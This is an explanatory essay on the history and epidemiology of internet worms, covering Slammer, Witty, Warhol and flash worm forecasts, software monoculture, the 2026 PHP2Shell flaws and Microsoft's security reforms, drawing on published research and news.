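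The ten-minute figure is an estimate. The researchers could not tell exactly when the worm infected each machine, so they worked from the rate of probing and calculated that 55 million probes a second would cover 90 per cent of the internet in a little over ten minutes. If the probes had arrived evenly at random, three minutes at that rate would have been enough. Congestion may explain some of the difference, since a vulnerable machine behind a blocked link was hard to reach. Most infections probably happened in the first few minutes, and ten minutes is best read as a cautious upper limit.

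Network saturation therefore slowed Slammer's spread but protected few machines from infection. It also caused much of the damage. Slammer had no destructive payload, but its traffic cut off whole sites and disrupted some cash machines and emergency call centres.

### Errors in the random-number generator

Slammer's author copied much of the code from a published exploit and made several mistakes in the part that chose addresses. The worm used a standard method for producing numbers that look random, which multiplies the last number by one constant, adds another and keeps the lowest 32 bits of the result. The author intended to use a well-known pair of constants but got the second one wrong, apparently by converting it incorrectly to a negative number and then adding it instead of subtracting it. Another wrong instruction failed to clear an old value from the processor, and that value altered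 the constant again.

The wrong constant split the sequence of numbers into many loops, some of them short, instead of one that passed through every possible address. Each copy of the worm stayed in one loop for as long as it ran, so many copies could never reach large parts of the internet.

This fault had much less effect than the similar one that crippled the first version of Code Red. Each copy of Slammer took its starting point from the number of milliseconds since its machine had last started, so different copies landed in different loops. A copy's chance of landing in a loop was proportional to the loop's length, so together the copies probed all addresses about equally. In the talk slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, Weaver, Staniford and colleagues conclude that the errors did not limit the spread much. The errors may have given a little protection inside organisations,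 because many copies never probed the network they were on.

Slammer's errors did make the clean-up harder. After Code Red, anyone with a large enough block of unused addresses could list the infected machines by waiting for them to probe it. This method missed many copies of Slammer, because they would never probe a given block. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour and were sure there were more.

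### Filtering and clean-up

Slammer always sent its packets to UDP port 1434. A port number directs a packet to a particular program, and little essential traffic used this one, so an operator could block the worm by setting a router or firewall to discard everything sent to that port. Moore, Paxson and colleagues, in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), describe this as an ideal case for filtering. Code Red was much harder to block because it used port 80, the port for ordinary web traffic. A site that blocked incoming traffic on port 80 also closed its own website to visitors, unless it had equipment that could recognise the worm by its contents.

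Many sites began filtering Slammer within an hour. According to Weaver and colleagues, the response became substantial after two or three hours, which they thought quick for a Friday night in the United States. Traffic fell as the filters took effect, and most of the large backbone networks had coped throughout. Filtering restored network service, but it didn't reduce the number of infections because the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine before the first filter was in place.

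The fall in traffic does not show how many machines their owners had repaired, either, because a filter discards a worm's packets after they leave the infected machine, which can go on sending them. To repair the machine, someone had to find it, restart it and install the patch. Restarting removed Slammer because, like Code Red, it ran only in memory. None of the steps Weaver's group lists for Slammer writes anything to disk. But the patch or a filter had to be in place before the machine reconnected, because at 55 million probes a second, an average address received one every 78 seconds.

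Slammer lived only in memory, which made it easy to remove from a machine but probably did little to slow it, since it needed only minutes to spread. It fit in a single packet, which made it fast but also easy to filter. Its constant, conspicuous scanning also helped defenders, as overload had in 1988. Moore and colleagues pointed out that a better-designed worm could have stopped scanning after ten minutes and stayed dormant on 75,000 machines. Identifying the attack would then have taken hours or days, and defenders might never have found many of the infected machines.

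It is less clear how long owners took to patch against Slammer, because neither of the two analyses by Moore and Paxson's group includes a repair survey like the one that followed Code Red. The Code Red figures are the better guide, and they suggest that most machines took weeks to patch and the rest took longer. Staff at the University of California, Berkeley, also had to reset several network switches after removing the infected machines.

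### The forecast of 2002

In a paper published several months before Slammer, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver warned that much faster worms were possible. They looked for ways to remove the delays that had slowed Code Red.

A worm that starts from one machine spends most of its time infecting the first 10,000 or so machines, even though growth is exponential. An attacker could avoid this by preparing a "hit list" of 10,000 to 50,000 machines that were probably vulnerable. Each time the worm infected a machine on the list, it would give the new copy half of its remaining targets, so the copies would get through the whole list in seconds.

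Random scanning is also wasteful late in an outbreak, when most probes reach machines that the worm has already infected. Staniford's group proposed having all the copies follow the same shuffled list of every internet address, each starting at a different place. A copy that reached an infected machine would jump elsewhere in the list, because another copy was already working through that stretch. After several such encounters, a sign that the work was finished, it would stop scanning.

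They called a worm that combined these methods a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark about fifteen minutes of fame. In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines and 100 probes a second from each infected one, a worm that scanned at random took a little under an hour to spread. Adding the hit list and the shared order cut this to about 15 minutes. A more extreme version, the flash worm, would start with the addresses of nearly every machine running the target software. If each copy infected ten others, the worm would reach 3 million web servers in seven rounds, and the researchers thought this could take less than thirty seconds.

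Slammer confirmed the paper's main warning, that a worm could infect most of its victims before anyone could respond, and its more technical point that a worm could scan as fast as its internet connection allowed. But Slammer used none of the paper's elaborate methods. Weaver and colleagues found no sign of a hit list, and the worm initially spread like an ordinary random scanner. It spread faster than the simulated Warhol worm because it probed about 40 times as often. Flash worms remained untested, as did the paper's other main idea, a slow worm that would hide in normal traffic between file-sharing programs and might infect 9 million machines in a month without being noticed.

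Slammer also made rarer software a practical target. With 20,000 vulnerable machines, a worm that probed as fast as Slammer would have a doubling time of about 32 seconds, and the outbreak would be over in well under an hour. People had assumed that a scanning worm could not do much with fewer than about 20,000 vulnerable machines, because its probes would so seldom find one.

The forecast and the outbreak both implied that people were too slow to contain such a worm by hand. *Internet Quarantine* shows how much too slow, using simulations in which every network in the world began filtering a worm's packets as soon as an alert went out. An alert within two hours kept Code Red infections below 1 per cent, but a worm that sent 1,000 probes a second into the same population required an alert within about two minutes. Infections by the faster worm would double every 8.3 seconds, almost exactly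 the published figure for Slammer. The real filters against Slammer took an hour or more to put in place.

A fast response alone would not have been enough, because worms can use any unfiltered path. When only the hundred largest internet providers filtered traffic in the simulation, they covered 99.7 per cent of the routes between networks. A worm sending 100 probes a second still reached at least 18 per cent of its potential victims, even if the providers reacted instantly. Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004), in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, therefore proposed building the defence into an organisation's own network equipment, to confine a worm to a small part of the network. Their method could cut off a scanning machine after fewer than ten probes. Early in the outbreak, an average machine infected with Slammer sent ten probes in about 2.5 milliseconds.

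## The Witty worm of 2004 and the choice of payload

The Witty worm began to spread at about 04:45 UTC on 20 March 2004. It overwrote parts of the disks of the machines it infected, whereas Slammer had left files alone. In *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, Shannon and Moore (2004) called Witty the first widely propagated internet worm with a destructive payload.

Witty infected machines through security software sold by Internet Security Systems (ISS). The company's firewalls and intrusion detectors, including BlackICE and RealSecure, inspected incoming traffic for attacks. The code that inspected messages from ICQ, an instant-messaging service, treated any UDP packet sent from port 4000 as an ICQ message. This code had a buffer overflow, so one packet was enough to infect a machine, even if no program on it was listening for messages.

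The security firm eEye found the flaw on 8 March. Weaver and Ellis write in *Reflections on Witty* that ISS released corrected versions the next day and that eEye published its advisory on 18 March. Shannon and Moore date the corrected versions to 18 March as well. Either way, the public learned of the flaw only about a day before the worm arrived. The victims had taken the trouble to run a firewall, and Shannon and Moore thought nobody could reasonably expect more of an ordinary user. They concluded that relying on users to install patches had "failed spectacularly".

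### Spreading and overwriting by turns

An infected machine sent 20,000 copies of the worm to random addresses. The worm then picked a number from 0 to 7 and tried to open the disk with that number. If the disk existed, the worm wrote about 65 kilobytes of data over a random part of it. Whether or not the disk existed, the worm then sent another 20,000 copies and repeated the process until someone restarted the machine or the damage crashed it, often permanently.

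Only about 12,000 machines were vulnerable, less than a sixth of the number that Slammer infected. Witty had infected most of them after 45 minutes. At the peak, the infected machines sent more than 11 million packets a second, which implies a growth rate *K* of about 0.0026 a second and a doubling time of four and a half minutes. Witty grew about thirty times more slowly than Slammer but still finished spreading before anyone could organise a response.

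Twelve hours after the release, half of the infected machines had stopped sending. Shannon and Moore attributed this mainly to the payload, and partly to filtering and clean-up. This is a judgement, because a network telescope cannot distinguish a crashed machine from a disconnected one. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post on the blog of the antivirus firm F-Secure, thought the count of 12,000 was too low, because many machines had corrupted themselves almost at once and firewalls could have hidden the traffic of others.

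### Reconstructing the outbreak from stray packets

The largest network telescopes received about one in every 256 of Witty's packets. In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) found that a single packet was enough to work out the state of the sender's random-number generator. The worm built each destination address and port from the top 16 bits of three successive 32-bit numbers from the generator. The missing half of the first number had only 65,536 possible values, and in the researchers' tests only one fitted the other two numbers. They could then run the generator forwards or backwards to recover what the machine had done between the packets they saw.

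The worm restarted its random number generator from the machine's clock each time it opened a disk, so a break in the number sequence showed that it had opened one. Kumar and his co-authors used these breaks to count the disks on 100 infected machines and found that 52 had only one. They could not tell what data the worm had overwritten, and neither they nor Shannon and Moore counted what owners lost.

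Witty's author also spared part of the internet by mistake. The worm built each target address from the top halves of two successive random numbers, so 431,554,560 addresses, about 10 per cent of the total, could never come up. A similar share of the vulnerable machines probably escaped random scanning for this reason, regardless of their defences.

One machine, at a European internet provider, was running different code from all the others. Kumar and colleagues identified it as "Patient Zero", the machine the author used to launch the worm, and gave its address to the police. How the worm spread from there is disputed. The telescope recorded 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds. Shannon and Moore calculated that a single copy had practically no chance of finding so many at random, and concluded that the author had either used a hit list or already controlled the machines. Kumar's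 group traced the 110 to a US military installation and favoured the hit list. They speculated that the author was an ISS "insider" who knew which customers ran the flawed products. A mailing-list message, *analysis of the Witty worm*, called the accusation gratuitous.

Errata Security (2014) offered a different explanation. Shannon and Moore's calculation assumes that a packet could infect a machine only if it was sent to that machine's address. But some ISS products monitored whole networks, and a packet sent to any address on those networks could infect them. A sensor watching 16 million addresses was 16 million times as likely to be infected as an ordinary computer.

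Errata Security's evidence was the padding at the end of the packets. The launching program sent packets of 647 bytes, while the worm itself sent at least 768. Each machine infected directly by the launcher therefore filled at least 121 bytes with whatever was in its memory, and all later copies kept that padding. A hit list of a hundred machines should have produced about a hundred different versions of the padding, but Errata Security found two.

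Kumar's group had rejected the idea that the early machines were infected sensors, because many of them had received no worm packets on their local block of addresses before they began to send. Errata Security answered that the addresses belonged to Fort Huachuca, whose staff ran sensors on Army networks elsewhere. A sensor could have caught the worm on the distant network it was watching. This seems the better explanation because it accounts for the absence of local worm packets, but it depends on one firm's interpretation of the packet data.

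The dispute over the hit list affects what anyone can infer about the worm's author. Weaver and Ellis had earlier argued from the same 110 machines that he probably had ties to the criminal underground, an inference criticized as mistaken on the blog jmason.ie (2004). If there was no hit list, the early infections support neither the underground theory nor the insider theory.

The seeding matters much less for the outcome. The logistic formula, with *K* at 0.0026, gives about 45 minutes for a worm starting from 110 machines to infect 90 per cent of 12,000, and about 75 minutes for one starting from a single machine. A passage quoted in the comments on Schneier on Security's *Analysis of the Witty Worm* (2005) estimates that Witty would have spread worldwide in under two hours without any seeding.

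### How far payload decides the damage

| | Slammer, 2003 | Witty, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | at least 75,000 | about 12,000 |
| Time to infect most of them | under 10 minutes | about 45 minutes |
| Size of the worm's code | 376 bytes | 637 bytes |
| Effect on files | none | random parts of the disk overwritten |
| Repair | restart and patch | often a reinstallation, and a backup for lost data |

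Slammer spread faster and further than Witty, but a restart and a patch returned an infected machine to its earlier state. Witty overwrote data on disk, which could stop a machine from starting and destroy the only copy of a file. A restart stopped Witty too, so an owner who acted quickly might lose little. At 60 packets a second, towards the upper end for a home connection, Witty overwrote part of the disk on a single-disk machine about every 44 minutes on average. But the damaged file could be one that nobody would open for months, and by then the backups might contain only the damaged version.

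The comparison supports the claim that payload determines damage more than speed or reach does, as long as damage means permanent loss. The claim does not hold for interrupted services. Slammer's traffic alone led to cancelled flights and interfered with elections, and Witty may well have caused less disruption in total than Slammer because it infected so few machines. The worst case is a worm that reaches many machines and carries a payload that leaves little on each for its owner to recover.

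Moore and colleagues thought that Slammer's effects would probably have been "far more severe" with a malicious payload. Witty's code includes a routine that writes to the disk, yet it is only 261 bytes longer than Slammer's and still fits in one packet. A slightly larger Slammer could therefore have erased drives, provided that the hijacked database program had permission to write to them.

### Does a destructive worm limit itself?

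The common objection that such a worm would defeat itself, because a machine with an erased disk cannot infect others, holds only if infected machines fail quickly enough. If an infected machine keeps running for *L* seconds on average, then early in the outbreak it infects *KL* others in that time. The outbreak grows if *KL* is above 1 and fades if *KL* is below 1, because each generation of infections is then smaller than the last.

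Now suppose that infected machines fail at a constant rate of 1/*L*. The number of live infections grows at the rate *K* − 1/*L*, so its doubling time is

(ln 2) / (*K* − 1/*L*)

The share *z* of vulnerable machines that the worm eventually infects is the solution of

*z* = 1 − *e*^(−*KLz*)

This is the standard result for an epidemic in which victims die or become immune. Slammer's *K* was about 0.082 per second, so 1/*K* was about 12 seconds.

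| Average life of an infected machine | *KL* | Doubling time | Share eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 0.98 | none, the outbreak fades | almost none |
| 20 seconds | 1.6 | 22 seconds | 66 per cent |
| 30 seconds | 2.4 | 14.4 seconds | 89 per cent |
| 60 seconds | 4.9 | 10.7 seconds | 99 per cent |
| Unlimited | | 8.5 seconds | 100 per cent |

A version of Slammer that killed its hosts after a minute on average would still have infected almost all of the machines that the real worm did. If every machine lasted exactly a minute, the doubling time would rise only to about 8.6 seconds, because no machine would fail early. With the higher published estimate of *K*, 7 a minute, the worm could spread even if machines lasted only nine seconds on average. The shares in the last column are rough because the model ignores the congestion that slowed the real Slammer. Congestion would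 have reduced each machine's output, but dead machines would also have freed capacity for the others.

Witty stayed far above the threshold. At the start of the outbreak, each round of 20,000 packets reached an average of 0.056 victims, so a machine had to last about 18 rounds to infect one other. On a machine with one disk, only one in eight attempts to open a disk succeeded, so 18 rounds meant two or three overwrites. At the average rate of 357 packets a second, 18 rounds took about 17 minutes. Half of the machines the telescope detected were still sending after twelve hours. Machines that crashed almost immediately may not have been counted, but there were clearly too few of them to stop the worm.

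Destruction does shorten an outbreak. Code Red could return in August 2001 through infected machines that were still running and unpatched. By contrast, the number of machines infected with Witty fell within hours, but by then the worm had infected nearly every machine it could reach.

A worm's author can also avoid the trade-off by delaying the payload. Slammer needed at most ten minutes to spread, so a payload set to start after fifteen minutes would not have reduced the number of machines it infected. The threshold matters only for a worm that starts destroying its hosts immediately.

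### The worst-case estimate

Two months after Witty, Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson published *A Worst-Case Worm*, which tried to estimate the cost of a worm with both a wide reach and a destructive payload. Bekker (2004) reported in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* that they imagined the worst plausible attack on common Windows services in the United States and crudely calculated its cost, to help judge how much to spend on defence. Donelan (2004) gave their range as $52 billion to $103 billion in *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a message to network operators.

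The operators who discussed the paper talked of 50 million PCs failing in one morning. With that many failures, the estimate works out to about $1,000 to $2,100 a machine. That is well below the $7,000 a machine implied by the Computer Economics estimate for Code Red and its successors, even though those worms mostly did far less damage to the machines they infected. The gap suggests that the two estimates cover different things and that neither is reliable to much better than its order of magnitude.

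Donelan objected that some people already rebuilt their Windows computers several times a year, and he asked how much extra a worm would cost firms that had budgeted for this. The objection has some force for a single machine. But an owner who plans a rebuild copies the files off first, and a technician who has a spare computer for one user does not have one for everybody in the building. If tens of millions of machines failed together, replacements and people to install them would run short, and each extra day of waiting would add to the cost.

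### Why most authors chose milder payloads

Nobody had to invent anything to build a worm of this kind, so its absence before 2004 needs an explanation. There is little evidence about motives. For example, Moore and colleagues found very few clues to who wrote Slammer, or why.

Profit is probably the best explanation for the payloads that served a business. A machine that relays junk mail or supplies passwords earns money only while it works and its owner suspects nothing, so a criminal who erased its disk would lose that income. Shannon and Moore considered botnets, networks of hijacked machines under one person's control, a more sinister threat than worms. They noted that botnets were much stealthier and could change their function over time.

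Curiosity explains other cases, because an author who wants to see whether a worm will spread doesn't need a payload to find out. Fear of being caught may also have restrained some people, since destroying data gives the police a stronger reason to investigate and the courts a stronger reason to punish. But this fear was never much of a barrier for someone careful. Kumar and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could hide by launching a worm through a chain of compromised machines, and they thought Witty's author had exposed Patient Zero purely by mistake.

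Weaver and Ellis described Witty's author as the first to combine "both skill and substantial malice". If they were right, the rarity of that combination had protected people until then, and one person was enough to end that protection. Later worm authors also chose destruction, as with NotPetya in 2017, and some of the package-registry worms of 2025 and 2026 combined theft with wiping.

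## Shared software and the reach of a worm

A worm can infect only machines that have the flaw it exploits. Witty could infect only about 12,000 machines because few people ran the security products it attacked. Blaster attacked Windows in August 2003 and infected more than 1.4 million machines in under a month, according to *Risks of Monoculture*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*. A few weeks after Blaster, a group of security specialists publicly argued that far too many computers ran the same software.

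### The argument of 2003

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, objected to software monoculture, the wide use of the same software, because it lets one flaw expose many machines. Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors, later summarized the report as claiming that monocultures are dangerous and that Microsoft was the most dangerous company because it had created the largest ones.

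Daniel Geer, the lead author, restated the case in Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), a published exchange of views. He thought only two kinds of computer attack could threaten a whole country. The first would disable something unique and essential, such as an airport's approach radar, and a government could guard against it by paying for duplicates and layers of defence. The second would cause a cascade failure, in which each computer that falls to an attack begins attacking others. Cascades spread most easily when the machines are identical, because the attacker has no decisions to make and needs "only the discovery of as-yet-unattacked systems". Geer compared Windows to a single-crop farm that needs ever more fertiliser and pesticide, and stays worthwhile only while it can draw on something free, such as clean water. He thought the hidden subsidy for computers was the labour of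 system administrators. He concluded that diversity of platforms was the only answer.

Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, gave two reasons why common products suffer more from worms. Attackers prefer to target them, and each attempt to spread is more likely to succeed when a high fraction of machines run the product. The second reason corresponds to *N*, the number of vulnerable machines, in the formula for a scanning worm's growth rate, *K* = *sN*/2³².

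It is less clear how much sharing is too much. *The Evolution of Security* (Geer, 2007) cites simulations at George Mason University in which the risk of general collapse jumped once about 40 per cent of computers were alike. The formula has no such threshold, because *K* rises in proportion to *N*. The 40 per cent figure probably depends on how the simulated computers were connected, so it would be unwise to use it as a safety limit.

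### Ten platforms instead of one

If Slammer's 75,000 victims had run ten different database programs, with 7,500 machines on each and no code in common, a worm with one exploit could have infected at most 7,500 of them. *N*, and therefore *K*, would have been a tenth of its real value, and the doubling time would have risen from the published 8.5 seconds to 85 seconds.

| | Machines within reach | Doubling time | Time to infect 90 per cent of them |
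|---|---|---|---|
| One platform, one exploit | 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | 2.7 minutes |
| Ten platforms, one exploit | 7,500 | 85 seconds | 23 minutes |
| Ten platforms, ten exploits | 75,000 | 85 seconds | 27 minutes |

The last column is calculated from a logistic curve that starts with a single infected machine and ignores congestion. By these figures, diversity would have spared 67,500 machines but given defenders only about 20 more minutes. Filtering against the real Slammer did not become substantial for two or three hours, so the other 7,500 machines would have been lost before anyone could organise a response.

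Software diversity would also have reduced traffic less than it reduced infections. If Slammer had infected only 7,500 machines, a tenth of the actual number, they could still have sent 30 million probes a second, at 4,000 each. Congestion limited the actual worm to about 55 million. The smaller outbreak could therefore have produced up to about half of the traffic, which caused most of Slammer's damage.

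The bottom row of the table covers an attacker who has all ten exploits. If each packet carries one of them, picked at random, the worm has ten times as many machines to hit, but only a tenth of its hits carry the right exploit. It grows no faster than the single-exploit version, but it eventually reaches all of the machines. Carrying several exploits removes the main benefit of diversity, which is limiting how many machines a worm can reach, and leaves the minor one, which is slowing its growth. Such a worm was plausible in 2003, since the Morris worm had already used four routes of entry and Nimda at least five. But ten unrelated exploits are much more work than one, and Slammer's author had copied his from somebody else.

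### What diversity costs

Buyers of desktop computers never had ten platforms to choose from. Bradner (2004), in *Just how is this news?*, agreed that an organisation with operating systems from ten vendors would have only a tenth of its machines at risk, but doubted that anyone could find more than three. If Slammer's victims had been split equally among three platforms, one exploit would have reached 25,000 of them, and the doubling time would have been about 26 seconds.

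Dave Aucsmith, replying to Geer, pointed out that firms standardise to save on buying, running and maintaining their computers, and that they would have to rewrite their own applications for every extra platform. Airlines likewise don't buy as many types of aircraft as they can just in case a design defect grounds one of them. Cowan (2003), in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, thought that running different systems was a bad choice even for security. Designers make the same mistakes, so an attacker needs less than twice the effort to defeat two different systems, while the defender needs more than twice the effort to run them.

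By 2010 Schneier himself had doubts. He argued in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that one operating system locked down by experts is far safer than two configured by people who know each less well. He added that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts.

Cowan and Schneier are persuasive about a single organisation, where an intruder may need only one way in. Geer was concerned with a cascade across the whole internet, where the number of machines compromised together matters more. A firm that adopts unusual software pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to strangers whose machines it will not infect. *Risks of Monoculture* described this as a tragedy of the commons. The objections do not refute the claim that shared software lets a worm reach more machines, but they largely explain why so few firms diversified.

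Uniform machines are also easier to look after. By 2007 Geer accepted that administrators might manage them all, with automation on an industrial scale. The US Air Force was then planning to put almost identical software on every desktop computer and asked for advice. Ken Birman and Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported on a workshop of specialists that recommended going ahead. The participants believed that most attacks exploited mistakes in how machines were set up, though they had no data to confirm this, and that a single configuration built by experts would contain fewer such mistakes. They also expected attackers to respond by looking for flaws in the software itself, and every machine would share those flaws.

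Their remedy was artificial diversity. A computer can randomly rearrange a program's layout in memory each time it loads the program, without changing what the program does. An exploit written for one layout will then usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. The crash still stops the service, which Birman and Schneider thought a serious drawback for a military network. Random layout also doesn't help against a weakness in a protocol that all the machines must use to communicate.

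An automatic update quickly reaches many machines running the same software, and so does any mistake in it. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike, without any attacker being involved, sent its customers' Windows machines a faulty update that made them crash and kept them from restarting normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had failed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Many could not stay running long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to delete the faulty file by hand, one machine at a time. CrowdStrike reported about 97 per cent of the affected software back online by 25 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. The update did not erase files. A destructive worm on the same machines would have required the same repairs and also destroyed data.

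### From installed base to vulnerable population

Schneier's other objection was that computers running the same product are less alike than they look. The Storm worm of 2007 infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, which he attributed to differences in antivirus software, firewalls, patches and settings. Storm is a poor test because it relied largely on people opening email attachments, and many machines escaped because nobody did. The example still rests on a sound distinction between a product's installed base, which is every machine that runs it, and *N*, which includes only the machines that a particular worm can both reach and infect.

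Suppose a program has a million copies in use. If 60 per cent are versions that contain the flaw, half of those lack the patch, and a quarter of the unpatched copies accept connections from the internet, the worm has 75,000 possible victims. Each reduction slows the worm exactly as extra platforms would. If nine in ten of Slammer's victims had installed the patch, *K* would have fallen as far as in the ten-platform case, at much less expense. But a patch only helps against a flaw that somebody has already found and fixed, and diversity gives some protection against the others.

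Patches remove a flaw, while firewalls and address translation block a worm's path to machines that may still have it. A home or office router typically shares one public address among several computers and discards incoming connections that none of them asked for, so a worm scanning from outside never reaches them. But someone may carry an infected laptop into the building, where vulnerable machines fill much more of the address range. On the open internet, about one random probe in 57,000 would have reached a machine vulnerable to Slammer. In an office with 50 vulnerable machines on a block of 256 addresses, about one in five random probes of that block would reach one. A firm can thus be a small part of *N* seen from outside and still lose nearly everything once a worm is in, as happened on Maersk's single Windows network in 2017.

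### PHP2Shell, October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs behind roughly 70 per cent of the websites whose server language is identifiable, according to The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell, and why did it force websites around the world* (2026). On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. In one, PHP runs out of memory halfway through a request and then treats half-built data as complete. In the other, PHP keeps a reference to memory it has already released, and the next request may use that reference. Three research teams had found the flaws that summer with help from AI tools. The maintainers, one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, had known of the underlying problem for two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability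 post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

Details leaked on 20 October, which forced the developers to publish a day early. Security agencies advised anyone who could not patch in time to take their sites offline, and many did. The Korea Times' *Govts, companies take websites offline over PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the Finnish government's public web services, the Czech government's website, French prefectures, the Port of Rotterdam and many Dutch hospital websites. Officials in Germany and Finland said they knew of no attack on their own systems. The first widespread harm from PHP2Shell was therefore downtime that defenders chose, as it partly was in 1988.

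The exposed servers are hard to count. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that nearly a week after the release, Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 32.5 million PHP services on vulnerable versions, 11.2 million on fixed ones and over 60 million that did not reveal their version. About three-quarters of the services with a visible version therefore appeared vulnerable. Some of these were safe, because Linux distributors often add a fix to an older version without changing the version number. Shodan, a rival scanner, found only about 884,000 machines running PHP 8.1 or older, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* (2026). Censys counts services and Shodan counts machines, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

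Patching began fast and then slowed sharply. Owners and hosting companies upgraded roughly 4.3 million services on each of 22 and 23 October, about a tenth of those with a visible version each day. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* (2026) gives the Censys count of vulnerable installations on 23 October as 34.4 million, so the pace over the next few days was nearer 1 per cent a day, no faster than owners patched in July 2001 between Code Red's two outbreaks. The counts combine automatic and manual updates, so they don't measure the speed of automatic updating alone. If most of the early upgrades were automatic or made in bulk by hosting companies, one would expect a two-day burst like this.

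In *php2shell PHP Flaw* (2026), one such company, hosting.com, says it began updating its managed servers on 21 October, and customers did not have to do anything. Its supplier had also backported the fix to old versions of PHP, so sites could stay on those versions safely. This is the strongest argument for uniform systems, but it depends on someone competent running them.

Many PHP sites have nobody like that. About 73 per cent of installations ran versions that the developers no longer supported. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that the developers published source code for repairing versions 7.4 to 8.1, which somebody had to build and install. They published nothing for 7.3 and earlier. Moving to a current version can break a site's themes and plugins. On 19 November, Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that more than half of the over 50 million exposed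 servers were still unpatched. The developers' next release fixed a flaw that gets around the October repair, so even careful owners had to update again. Root.cz's *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu* (2026) reports that version 8.1 and older got no fix for this flaw.

Tens of millions of servers were open to attack for weeks, but one obstacle to a worm was that an attacker needs to know the exact version and build of PHP on the target. The security firm Kaspersky, whose findings appear in @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026), added that success depends on memory settings, how the server handles requests and the application, which makes a universal exploit hard to write. Hacktron considered both flaws proven on servers that run PHP inside the Apache web server, but only one of them on PHP-FPM, another common setup.

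Differences between software builds could greatly slow a worm and limit its reach. @IT put the number of servers still vulnerable in early November at about 29 million. If each had its own address, and a worm probed 6 times a second, the lower estimate for Code Red, infections would double every 17 seconds with an exploit that worked on every server. With an exploit that worked on one server in a hundred, they would double every 29 minutes, and the worm could infect at most about 290,000 servers. The one in a hundred is only an assumption, and an attacker could raise it by writing versions for the most common builds, since many servers run identical ones.

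Random memory layout was a weaker obstacle. Researchers at VulnCheck combined the two flaws in an exploit that gets around it. According to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* (2026), the first attackers known to have succeeded also read data from the server's memory before running a command. Artificial diversity protects a program only while attackers cannot find out its layout.

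Those attackers had broken into a honeypot, a machine that the researcher Adel Karimi had left exposed to attract attacks. By 22 October the network company Cloudflare had recorded millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, but Kovacs (2026), in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*, reported on the 23rd that nobody had confirmed a successful one. The honeypot break-in came the next day, and a second expert checked the evidence. On 26 October the security firm Dream reported that intruders had combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take full control of 25 firewalls and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counts 24 firewalls, which would fit if the remaining machine was a management server. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers,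 Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the exploit as AI-assisted and the attacker as suspected of links to China.

This was a targeted intrusion, not a worm outbreak. The intruders picked 240 targets from about 19,000 devices and stole passwords, private keys and user lists. The closest thing to self-spreading code was a variant of Mirai, malware that builds botnets, but the security firm Sophos blocked the attempt to install it. Kaspersky knew of no mass compromise by 3 November, and the Cybernews report of 19 November cited no intrusion larger than the one Dream had found. The true number of victims may be higher. The Legal 500's *PHP2Shell* (2026) warns that an attacker who only read a server's memory may have left no trace in its logs, so some owners will never know whether they need to replace their keys and passwords.

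## Reforms after 2001 and the test by Conficker

On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates emailed every Microsoft employee to say that security now mattered more than new features. In the memo, which The Register printed in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), Gates called the programme Trustworthy Computing. He wanted products to be secure as delivered and customers to receive fixes automatically. Code Red and Nimda had prompted much of this. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Michael Howard, who trained the company's developers, recalls that the two worms made some customers reconsider using IIS.

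The first reforms dealt with the exploit. Microsoft trained its programmers to avoid flaws and had them search existing code for more. This took years to help customers because they kept running older software. Slammer in January 2003 and Blaster that August both attacked products Microsoft had released before the memo.

Blaster exploited a buffer overflow in the Windows service that lets a program on one computer run a procedure on another. Microsoft released a patch on 16 July 2003. Ten days later somebody published working attack code, and the worm, which used that code, appeared on 11 August. Infections doubled about every nine minutes in the first few hours. The worm's author also programmed it to flood a Microsoft update site on certain dates. CERT/CC (2003) relayed reports that some affected machines could not stay connected long enough to download the patch. Nineteen research universities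 spent an average of about $300,000 each on five weeks of recovery.

### Patches, firewalls and memory protection

In 2003 Microsoft began releasing most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. The fixed date lets administrators plan their testing. But a patch that fixes a flaw also shows attackers where the flaw is. The Zotob worm of August 2005 arrived less than five days after Microsoft announced the flaw it used. Schneier (2005) writes in *The Zotob Storm* that the worm crippled some networks and went unnoticed on others. It is hard to tell whether the monthly schedule made owners patch sooner.

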